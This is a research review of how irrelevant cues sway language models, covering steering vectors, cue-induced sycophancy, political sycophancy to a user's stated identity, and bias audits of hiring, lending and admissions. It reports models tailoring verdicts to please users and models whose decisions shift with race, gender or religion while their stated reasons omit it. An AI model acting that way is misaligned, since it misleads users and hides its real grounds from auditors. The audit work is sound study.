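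Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had more success with a single direction per attribute at each layer. They extracted the directions from short synthetic scenarios and applied them to real résumés. Adding details such as a description of the company had produced gaps of up to 12 points between groups' interview rates. Moving the activations to the midpoint between the groups brought the gaps below 2.5 points in all the open models they tested.

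Removing the direction also removed a gap that ordinary prompts had produced, which is better evidence than a slope that the direction matters in real decisions. Adding a vector shows only that the model would respond if the concept were stronger. An auditor can combine the two approaches by running a swap test with names, repeating it with the activations held at the neutral point, and measuring how much of the gap disappears.

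Very different vectors can also have similar effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that, to a first approximation, adding a direction that the later layers ignore to a steering vector doesn't change the output. In their experiment, two sentiment vectors for Llama-3.1-8B had a cosine similarity of −0.54 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite), yet the resulting texts hardly differed in sentiment. That would also happen if neither vector had much effect, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the proof. A large slope doesn't establish that the vector represents gender without separate evidence, such as the correlation with names.

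The vector also depends on the texts used to extract it. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts from generated stories. Two vectors for the same pair, extracted from separate sets of eight stories per side, had a similarity of 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the similarity was 0.91 to 0.93, and vectors from two halves of a set of 1,000 had a similarity of 0.99. Using more stories removes most of the chance variation, but not the effect of choosing one kind of text over another. The two gender vectors for Ministral-8B have a similarity of 0.89, yet one slope is 2.5 times the other. The vector from the stereotype sentences may also capture traits such as caution, which could affect a credit decision independently of gender.

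In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested 36 behaviours on an older Llama model and found that steering worked more reliably when the individual training examples gave similar directions. An auditor can check how similar the directions are before starting. Braun also found that the effect of steering varies from one input to another, which is a reason to report the spread of the slopes as well as their average.

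Steering, like computing gradients, requires access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks steered open models with up to 27 billion parameters, but could test GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash only through prompts.

### Sobol' indices for parts of a model

An auditor may also want to know which parts of a model carry an irrelevant factor to the decision. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) adapt the total index to measure the influence of a model's components. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. They run the model on one prompt but replace one block's output at the last token with its output on another prompt. They then apply Jansen's estimator to the changes in the score, treating the block's output as the factor. For a second index, they set the block's output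 to zero instead. Comparing the two indices separates the effect of wrong information from that of missing information, much as replacing the officer's opinion differs from deleting it.

In one example, GPT-2 small correctly completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When Guo and colleagues replaced the output of the first MLP block with its output on a prompt about the Cologne Carnival, the correct answer fell from first place to 95th. Over 500 pairs of factual prompts, this block had an index of about 0.18 for replacement and 0.08 for deletion. It ranked first among the model's 24 blocks under replacement, but 9th, 11th and 13th under three standard methods.

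Changing the second prompt can show what kind of information a block carries. In a smaller set of factual prompts, the block's replacement index was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both their subject and the relation they asked about, such as citizenship. It fell to 0.081 when the relation was the same but only to 0.172 when the subject was the same, so the block mainly carried information about the relation. An auditor could similarly look for the blocks that pass on the officer's opinion by using pairs of loan files that differ only in that opinion. Guo and colleagues did not test irrelevant factors, and they used only GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with one-token answers.

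The index is also not a true share of the variance. A block's output depends on earlier blocks, so the blocks are not independent inputs, and the researchers paired similar prompts to keep the activations natural. They treat an index above 1 as a warning that a replacement may have produced an unnatural state, but a lower index doesn't prove that the state was natural.

### Where sensitivity to irrelevant cues comes from

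A developer who wants to reduce a model's sensitivity to irrelevant cues needs to know which stage of training causes it. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared models before and after alignment tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They tested five model families with 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven kinds of cue, including a user's suggested answer, an irrelevant fact, examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but gave the answer the cue suggested when it was present.

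The tuned Llama-3.1-8B flipped about 5,950 times and its untuned version 11 times. Gemma, Mistral and OLMo showed similar differences, but the untuned Qwen2.5-7B flipped more often than the tuned one. These are counts rather than rates, so an untuned model could also have a low count because it answered fewer questions correctly without the cue. For OLMo-2, the flip rate among questions the model answered correctly without the cue avoids this problem. It rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers.

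For each kind of cue, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues also extracted a direction by taking the model's average activation when it flipped its answer and subtracting the average when it resisted the cue. This direction represents giving in to the cue, whereas the gender vector represents gender itself. On data sets not used to extract it, the direction ranked a random flipped question above a random resisted one 69% to 82% of the time, depending on the model (chance is 50%).

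Subtracting the direction from the activations restored the correct answer in 7% to 20% of flips, at a strength that preserved at least 90% of the answers that were already correct. Subtracting a random direction restored fewer than 5%. The direction therefore affects the model's answers, but most flips remained, so an auditor who measured sensitivity only along this direction could miss much of the model's dependence on the cue.

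The directions also differed between cues. The similarity between the direction for a user's suggestion and the one for a fake earlier answer ranged from −0.25 in Llama to 0.40 in Gemma, although both cues name an answer. Their effects still overlapped. In a separate test on Llama at a higher strength, a cue's own direction restored 29.2% of flips on average, and another cue's direction restored 21.9%. An auditor should therefore extract a vector for each kind of cue instead of relying on one for sycophancy in general.

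All these results come from models that answered with a single letter. In a pilot experiment with models that reasoned before answering, the direction was much weaker and largely perpendicular to the one for direct answers, so a vector extracted in one setting may work poorly in the other.

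## Who the user is and what the user believes

A model's answer can change in response to a user's stated opinion or a fact about the user that only suggests one. Political questionnaires are useful for measuring both effects because surveys record which answers different groups of people prefer.

### One sentence about the asker

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models from five developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew Research Center political quiz, and about 1,550 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. They first asked every question without saying who was asking. They then took 587 of the questions, including the 500 survey questions that divided Democrats and Republicans most, and asked each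 under six conditions. In one condition, the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In another, the prompt presented the asker as a progressive Democrat. The questions and answer options stayed the same throughout, and the experiment produced 30,990 responses.

For the survey questions, the researchers measured whether each answer was closer to the answers of Democrats or of Republicans:

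| Stated identity | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of no identity |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative identity lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. On the Political Compass Test, scored here from −2 (left) to 2 (right), the conservative identity moved GPT-5 from −1.07 to 0.47, and five of the six models crossed the midpoint. Introducing the asker as a university researcher, which served as a control, changed little, so the models were not reacting to just any sentence about the asker.

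All six models shifted their answers more for a conservative user than for a progressive one whichever measure is used, though the ratio varies. The conservative identity had 8 times the effect of the progressive one on the average distance between the model's answers and those of the user's party. The progressive identity raised the share of Democratic-leaning answers by 10 to 17 points, so the ratio by that measure was at most about 6. A regression on individual questions gave a ratio of about 13.

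Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the asymmetry to a ceiling effect, since the models already answered like Democrats most of the time and had little room to move further left. They also argue that if the models had a fixed ideology, those furthest to the left should have shifted least when the asker was conservative. Instead, those models shifted most, with a correlation of 0.80 between the original leaning and the shift. This is weak evidence, because with six models such a correlation has a *p*-value of about 0.06. The shift is also measured from the original leaning, so if all six models gave identical answers to a conservative asker, those that started further left would automatically have shifted more.

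The researchers also asked the models which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear", using the 30 most partisan questions. The models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the asker's identity was not stated, 87% when the asker was a progressive, and 19% when the asker was a conservative. When asked to describe the likely asker, they mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses. These results suggest that the models assume a left-leaning asker when no identity is stated. But the models could also be reporting their own preferred answers, which were closer to Democrats' answers 75% to 82% of the time on strongly partisan questions.

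A model could also treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer in that role. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly explains part of the shift.

### Leaving the identity out is also a choice

An auditor who leaves out the asker's identity is still testing one kind of user, an unidentified person who sends multiple-choice questions. The model may answer other users differently, so no single baseline can give the model's own position.

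The choice of neutral-sounding asker changed the baseline only slightly. On the 30 most partisan questions, a student doing homework got almost the same answers as an unidentified asker, with a shift in distance from Democrats of −0.01. An "ordinary American" and a retiree got answers slightly further to the right, with shifts of 0.04 and 0.03. The shift for the conservative Republican was 0.47, so whether an auditor includes a conservative matters much more than which neutral asker they choose.

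Averaging over askers' identities can hide most of their effect on a model's answers. Suppose a model sides with Democrats on 75% of questions for an unidentified asker, 90% for a progressive and 30% for a conservative. The average for the two partisans is 60%, only 15 points below the baseline, even though their rates differ by 60 points. If the model moved equally far in both directions, the average would equal the baseline and the effect would disappear. The variance also depends on which identities the auditor includes. If all three askers are equally likely, the variance of the three rates is 0.065. If the auditor leaves out the conservative, it falls to 0.0056, less than a tenth as much.

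*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the verdicts directly. A model playing a user who was neutral, in favour or against held five-turn conversations with each of 13 assistants about 38 topics. An assistant that reaches the same verdict with every user has a stable position, while one that sides with both supporters and opponents is mirroring them. The median rate of mirroring was 50% when the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion and 79% when the user argued a case. Some of that increase may be legitimate, since arguments can contain evidence.

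### Identity and opinion are separate factors

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, varied identity and opinion independently. They gave 13 models 450 short news items about policy, with or without a description of the user's political group and with or without a comment arguing for one side. Three judge models rated each response from −10 (left) to 10 (right). The table gives the difference between the shifts that right-wing and left-wing users produced, for three of the models:

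| Model | Identity only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi-K2.5's answers moved towards the views it associated with the user's group but away from opinions the user stated. Across 13 models, the two effects had a rank correlation of −0.76, so a test that uses only stated opinions can miss models that respond strongly to identity. The prompts presented the task as writing an analysis for a user with a particular background, which may have made tailored answers more likely.

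When the prompt contained both the user's identity and opinion, the average size of the shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points, less than the 6.6 to 10.5 points from adding their separate shifts. The limits of the rating scale could explain part of this difference. Identity sometimes overrode opinion. For example, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved about 7 points to the right when a user from a group called Committed Conservatives argued for the left-wing side. The judges agreed with one another less when the prompt contained both factors, so the exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain.

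### How the user phrases an opinion

*Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether the form of a message affects sycophancy. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then turned each into ten messages that were not questions. These varied in certainty (a plain statement, a belief or a conviction), perspective ("I believe" or "the user believes") and whether they affirmed or denied the claim. Two judge models rated the answers of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

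Questions produced almost no sycophancy, and the other messages scored 24 percentage points higher. Part of this gap probably follows from the definition of sycophancy, since a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with. The definition doesn't explain the differences between beliefs and convictions, which both state an opinion. Sycophancy rose with the user's certainty and was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". The choice of judge affected the scores much more than the topic did, so an auditor should treat the judge as another factor.

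GPT-4o was notably more sycophantic than GPT-5 in this test. But in the political identity experiment, GPT-5 was one of the two models whose answers moved furthest for a conservative user, while GPT-4o was the only model to stay left of centre on the Political Compass Test. A model that agrees less with users' stated claims may therefore still respond strongly to who is asking.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions, using 21 ways of phrasing a correct or incorrect opinion. The most harmful phrasing was "We think the answer is [wrong answer]. What do we think the answer is?", which lowered average accuracy by 0.29, to 0.28. However, "we" includes the model, so the model may have treated the wrong answer as its own. The next most harmful phrasing attributed the wrong answer to an unnamed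 expert and lowered accuracy by 0.16.

Users' claims to be experts changed accuracy by at most 0.02. In the invented loan model used earlier, a claim of expertise determined whether the officer's opinion had any effect. Seo and colleagues found almost no such interaction on factual questions, though a bank's model might respond differently to an experienced loan officer.

*SyPS* tested nine open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on questions without a simple factual answer. One set contained statements based on unsupported assumptions. Another contained posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly, all from cases where an online community had decided that they had. These are the changes in the rate of sycophantic answers, compared with a neutral prompt:

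| Added to the prompt | Unsupported statements | Personal conduct |
|---|---|---|
| A request for reassurance | +22.4 points | +15.3 points |
| An expression of distress | −0.8 | +5.2 |
| An instruction to judge independently | −19.6 | −4.2 |

Two paraphrases of each addition gave similar results, except that the small effect of distress on unsupported statements changed sign.

*SyPS* also reports a sensitivity score, the share of pairs of prompt versions that get different verdicts on the same item. Eight versions make 28 pairs, so if *m* of the eight answers are sycophantic, the score is *m*(8 − *m*)/28. The variance of the verdicts is *m*(8 − *m*)/64, which is 7/16 of the score. Averaging this variance over items gives the numerator of the total index for the added text.

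For Llama-3.2-3B on unsupported statements, the average score was 0.234, which corresponds to a variance of 0.102. The total variance of a yes-or-no verdict can't exceed 0.25, so the total index is at least 41%. This figure includes any sampling noise. It also overstates the influence of irrelevant cues, because it includes the effect of the instruction to judge independently, which a model should follow.

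### Conversation history and memory

Chatbots can also learn about users from earlier conversations. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models requests for personal advice, either alone, after a student's conversation history, or after a short profile made from that history. A judge model checked whether the advice pointed out any wrongdoing by the person asking.

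The profile increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. The full history increased agreement by 25% for Llama 4 Scout, but an artificial conversation unrelated to any student increased it by 15%. More than half of that model's increase may therefore come from having any long conversation in the prompt. An auditor who compares a real history only with an empty one would attribute the whole increase to the user.

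The students also rated how well explanations of political topics by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini reflected their own views. Ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale when the model had correctly inferred their politics than when it could not.

### Variance shares in political answers

These experiments mostly report gaps or rates. Törnberg and Schimmel, AISI, Jain and colleagues, Nogueira and colleagues, and Seo and colleagues do not report how much of the variance in answers the user causes. *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Fu and colleagues, and *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) report variance shares.

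Bućan and colleagues gave seven models 70 political statements under 13 system prompts. One prompt was neutral, and the others told the model to adopt a political persona, at three levels of intensity. Repeating this ten times produced 63,700 responses. The system prompt explained 88% of the variance in economic position and 93% of the variance in position between progress and tradition. Differences between models explained 2.5% and 0.7%, and interactions between model and prompt explained 8.4% and 5.1%.

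The first two figures are high partly because, as the researchers acknowledge, they wrote personas that covered the whole political range. If the personas had moved the economic scores half as far and nothing else had changed, the prompt's share would have been about 65% and the model's about 7%. Bućan and colleagues contrast their result with an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, who kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire. In that audit, the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variance. The two results are compatible because each study varied a different factor.

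In a separate test of five models, Fu and colleagues found that an assigned persona explained only 11% to 25% of the variance in political stance. They scored individual responses, and 58% to 66% of the variance remained unexplained, mostly because of differences between news items. Scoring a whole questionnaire averages out these differences, so the persona explains a larger share of the variance.

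The persona results also help test the ceiling explanation. The strongest right-wing economic persona moved the models 52 points on average, compared with 38 for the strongest left-wing one. Yet the left-wing persona brought them closer to its end of the scale, because they had started on the left. The starting point doesn't explain every asymmetry, though. On the axis from authority to liberty, the models started near the middle, at about 56 out of 100, but an authoritarian persona moved them 50 points and a libertarian one only 29.

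A model that adopts an assigned persona is following an instruction, so these shares measure how much an operator can steer it, not how much an ordinary user's identity affects its answers.

### How much a model should update

A stated belief can be evidence, so ignoring it completely may also be a mistake. Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives A a probability of 85% and each other option 5%. A source then says the answer is B. If the source is right 70% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, Bayes' rule raises the probability of B to 27% and lowers that of A to 65%. The model should become less certain but still answer A. If the source is right 90% of the time, the probability of B rises to 59% and the model should switch. An evaluator who only counts changed answers would miss the first update and might mistake the second for sycophancy.

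*BASIL* computes such a benchmark from the model's own estimates. It asks how probable an outcome *X* is, and how probable a piece of evidence *E* would be if *X* were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives

P(*X* | *E*) = P(*E* | *X*)P(*X*) / [P(*E* | *X*)P(*X*) + P(*E* | not *X*)P(not *X*)]

The researchers compare this result with the probability the model states after seeing *E*, with and without the user's opinion. Their benchmark doesn't require a correct answer, so it also works for moral judgements. But *E* doesn't include the user's opinion, so the benchmark gives it no weight. An opinion can also reduce the model's error by accident. Adding the user's belief reduced GPT-4o mini's error by 0.10 when the model had reacted too weakly to the evidence, and increased it by about as much when the model had reacted too strongly.

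*BASIL* also compares the user's belief with the same belief attributed to another person. These are the average shifts in log-odds towards the stated belief for four of the models:

| Model | Another person holds the belief | Extra shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

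Most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when someone else held the belief, so a simple swap test would overstate how much it favours the user. The extra shift when the user held the belief isn't necessarily irrational, because a user may know more about their own situation than a stranger does.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that factual sycophancy comes from giving users' claims too much weight as evidence. They tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions. The models followed false claims more often when the prompt described the source as more accurate, and they followed credible outside sources more than users. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference.

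This last result is hard to explain if models adjust their answers to please an audience. But it doesn't refute Törnberg and Schimmel, who studied political opinions rather than facts. The conservative asker in their study was both a source of information and the audience for the answer. An auditor could separate these roles by telling the model that the asker will never see its answer.

A low rate of sycophancy can also mean that a model rarely changes its answer. Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, including cases where the suggestion corrected a mistake. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also ignored most of the good evidence.

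Training against sycophancy can have the same side effect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user merely objects and how often it corrects a wrong answer when given evidence. On a fact-checking task, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist objections reduced unjustified changes by 32.9 percentage points but also reduced justified corrections by about 50 points. On questions about less well-known people and works, the same kind of training improved both measures. An audit should therefore include a relevant factor, such as a reliable document, alongside the user's unsupported opinion. Like *BASIL*, both studies report shifts or rates rather than variance shares.

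### When to personalise

People often need a model to take their views into account. Someone who asks for help with a letter to a politician should get a letter that expresses their own position. Bućan and colleagues point out that steerable models can serve people across the political spectrum instead of imposing the developer's default. They also warn that when software infers a political profile from a user's history, nobody explicitly writes or approves that profile, so the user may be unable to inspect it.

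The case for adapting factual verdicts to the user is much weaker than the case for adapting their wording, because the facts don't depend on who asks. Agreement can also harm the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that sycophantic AI reduced users' prosocial intentions and increased their dependence on it (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026).

Whether a user's identity should affect an answer to a political question depends on the request. If a conservative asks how other conservatives see an issue, their identity helps define the question. If they ask for the model's own view or a balanced explanation, their identity should not change the substance of the answer. Otherwise, people with different politics could each receive a different account and regard it as neutral, and they may have trouble noticing that this has happened. In a study by Fu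 and colleagues, judges found that 18% of answers to neutral prompts treated one position as the only defensible one. This share rose to 38% when the user stated an opinion but only to 30% when the prompt gave just an identity, even though the identity clearly shifted the models' stance.

Developers also measure these behaviours. *SyPS* recounts that after an update made GPT-4o too sycophantic, OpenAI reported that the model could validate users' doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. Bućan and colleagues describe political evaluations by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's cover refusals, uneven coverage and emotional escalation, while Anthropic's compare responses to paired prompts. Pairs that express opposite political views can show whether a model helps one side more than the other. But a model that agrees equally with both sides could pass, so an auditor also has to check whether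 the model's verdict on the same question changes with the user.

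## Attributes of the people being judged

A loan applicant usually never sees the prompt and gets only one decision, so they cannot rephrase the question and compare answers as a user can. It takes an audit to show which of their attributes affected the decision. Most audits test race and gender, because someone has to choose the attributes in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues automated that choice. Their method searches for attributes that change a model's decisions but do not appear among the reasons the model gives.

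One study tested seven models on three tasks: choosing whom to interview for a software job (1,336 résumés), approving loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admitting students (1,500 synthetic applications). The models reasoned in writing before each decision.

### Searching for attributes that nobody listed

The method has five steps:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 applications and proposes attributes that might sway a biased reader. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
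2. For each attribute, GPT-4.1-mini writes two versions of an application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. GPT-5.2 then looks for attributes whose rewrites also change something else. This check removed 42% of the attributes that remained after the researchers merged duplicates.
3. The tested model decides on the original applications. If it cites an attribute as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the attribute drops out.
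4. The tested model decides on both versions of 200 applications, and the sample grows at each later stage. McNemar's test compares the decisions.
5. After each stage, an attribute drops out if the model cites it in more than 30% of the flipped decisions, or if its chance of ever reaching significance falls below 1%. Very strong evidence ends the test early.

McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the decision flipped. If *b* pairs flipped in one direction and *c* in the other, the test statistic is

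*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

If the attribute has no effect, flips are equally likely in either direction, so *z* is usually close to 0. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured loan applicants from a minority religion by 3.7 points. The reported *p*-value implies about 355 flips among the 2,500 pairs, roughly 224 in favour of the minority religion and 131 against it, which gives a *z* of 4.9.

The researchers divide the 5% significance level by the number of attributes they test. Checking the results after every stage makes a false alarm more likely, so they also require stronger evidence early on. An attribute that needs a *z* of 3.3 at the end needs about 6.6 after a quarter of the applications. The stopping rules saved about a third of the model calls.

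To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants. The method found 34 of the 40 biases they told the model to hide, and correctly excluded all 40 they told the model to state openly.

### What the search found

Every gender effect the method detected favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured Black or other minority applicants. The table gives the advantage in percentage points. A range means the method detected several versions of the attribute, such as pronouns and first names.

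| Model | Hiring: women | Hiring: Black applicants | Lending: women | Lending: minorities | Admissions: women | Admissions: minorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 | 2.1 | – | – | 4.9–5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – | – | – | – | 4.7–5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – | 2.7–2.8 | – | 4.3 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 | 1.5–1.7 | – | 2.6–2.7 | 2.6–2.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7–3.1 | 2.1 | – | – | – |
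| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 | 2.2 | 2.0–2.2 | 6.0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 | – | 3.7–6.0 | – | 4.6 |

In most cases marked with a dash, the model cited the attribute often enough for the method to exclude it, so a dash doesn't mean that the attribute had no effect.

The search also found attributes that would not appear on a list of protected groups. In lending, both Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured applications in flawless English over versions with grammatical errors, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. Both Gemma models also favoured a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. In hiring, QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish by 4.0 points, although the job didn't require it. The researchers then compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin on four other models. Spanish had the largest effect in three of them, and French and German had little effect, which suggests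 that Spanish partly signalled ethnicity. But they used only 200 pairs per language, and none of these effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

All 52 detected effects passed a test much stricter than the 95% level, but only 35 of them (67%) have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. The intervals are too wide because they treat the two versions of an application as if they came from unrelated applicants. For religion, the printed interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, but an interval that accounts for the pairing runs from about 2.2 to 5.2.

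The sizes of the effects are less certain than their existence. Arcuschin and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because their strict tests suppress borderline findings. But strict tests also tend to exaggerate the effects that remain, since an effect passes more easily when chance has inflated it. The researchers later regenerated the rewrites for nine hiring attributes and tested them on Gemma 3 12B. The four attributes that earlier runs had detected had an average effect of 1.6 points, and the other five averaged 2.0. Those five included knowledge of Microsoft Office, which an employer may reasonably value. Failure to detect an attribute is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't matter.

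### Influence that the stated reasons leave out

Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped loan decisions. In one pair, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern when it rejected the loan, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved the loan. In another, the applicant was a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. The model called this income suspicious for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, but called it strong and approved the loan when the application described him as African American. Either flip could be due to chance, because the model sampled its answers, but ethnicity moved approvals by 6.0 points over 1,490 pairs, and the model cited it in 1.7% of flips.

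Karvonen and Marks had found the same pattern by hand. They examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never acknowledged either. Someone who reads only the reasons for a single decision would therefore see nothing wrong, and would need to compare it with the decision on a second version of the résumé, with the race or gender changed, to detect the influence.

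Training a model to reason may not reduce the number of attributes that affect its decisions without being cited. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a base model, but only QwQ-32B had reinforcement learning for reasoning. In the lending task, the method excluded 97% of each model's significant attributes because the model cited them, which left three for each model.

However, the method can exclude a real bias because the model admits it. English proficiency, which the researchers carried over from lending to hiring, shifted hiring decisions by 21.5 points, but the method excluded it because the model cited it in 79% of its answers. The method also excludes an attribute that the model mentions only to dismiss. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the loan. If the background affected the decision anyway, that claim was false, yet the method would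 count the background as disclosed. An auditor of irrelevant factors should list the excluded attributes separately, with their effects.

### Why audits disagree

Karvonen and Marks used real résumés and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four open models had racial gaps below about 2 points. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture raised the gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. With the same kind of context, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason before answering removed these gaps, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back.

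The gap thus depends on how race interacts with the rest of the prompt. The researchers suspected that the company's language about diversity caused the gap, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted that language. Arcuschin and colleagues used the same résumés with written reasoning, and they attribute their smaller gaps to that reasoning.

Real job applications produced smaller gaps in the same direction. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained 801 applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders, and asked models to rate the candidates from 1 to 5. Women generally scored slightly higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates slightly higher than White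 ones. The pattern in GPT-3.5 persisted when the researchers replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), extends the audit to eleven models. According to its *Supplemental Material*, the rating gaps correspond to differences of a few percentage points in hiring rates.

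*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, had 20 models choose between two people instead of assessing them one at a time. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time. In twelve scenarios where being selected was desirable, such as a promotion or a mortgage, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. In twelve where it was undesirable, such as a layoff or an eviction, they chose the man 51.3% of the time. The models therefore favored women in both sets, but much less in the second, and an audit that covered only promotions would have missed this difference.

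A forced choice can also turn a tiny preference into a large gap. If a man and a woman submit equally good applications and the model slightly favours women, it could approve both when it assesses them separately but choose the woman every time it has to pick one. Rozado cites an earlier study in which models favoured women in pairs but came close to parity when they rated résumés individually. The models also picked the first-listed person 57.2% of the time in the desirable scenarios, so position mattered about as much as gender.

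Other audits found effects in the opposite direction. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that models often favoured White over Hispanic applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* points to model age as one reason for such conflicts, since the older models it tested favoured White applicants and the newer ones did not. Age can't be the only reason, though, because *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias while the other found neither.

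The effect of an attribute may also depend on how it reaches the model. Stating an applicant's minority ethnicity helped the applicant with Claude Sonnet 4, whereas the mortgage audit found that a minority neighbourhood hurt applicants with Llama-3.1-8B. Likewise, steering towards a Black identity raised conviction rates in models that convicted less often when the prompt stated that the defendant was Black. Karvonen and Marks found that models also favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni group of a historically Black college. Because membership is a proxy for race, this is evidence against the explanation that training against discrimination works on explicit labels but misses proxies.

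Arcuschin and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues both suggest that training meant to reduce bias has overcorrected, but neither group has direct evidence. A good test would compare a model before and after that training across different occupations, since a preference for women among software engineers might not extend to nurses.

### Combinations and effects that cancel

A test that changes one attribute at a time can miss how attributes combine. Suppose a model invites these shares of equally qualified candidates to an interview:

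| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 51% | 50.5% |
| Black | 48% | 53% | 50.5% |
| Average | 49% | 52% | |

The average gap between Black and White candidates is zero, but Black men do worse than White men and Black women do better than White women. An auditor who tested race and gender separately would report a 3-point advantage for women and no racial bias.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues had five models score résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than similar men, but gave Black men lower scores than similar White men. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, models accepted applicants with masculine White names most often and those with masculine Hispanic names least often.

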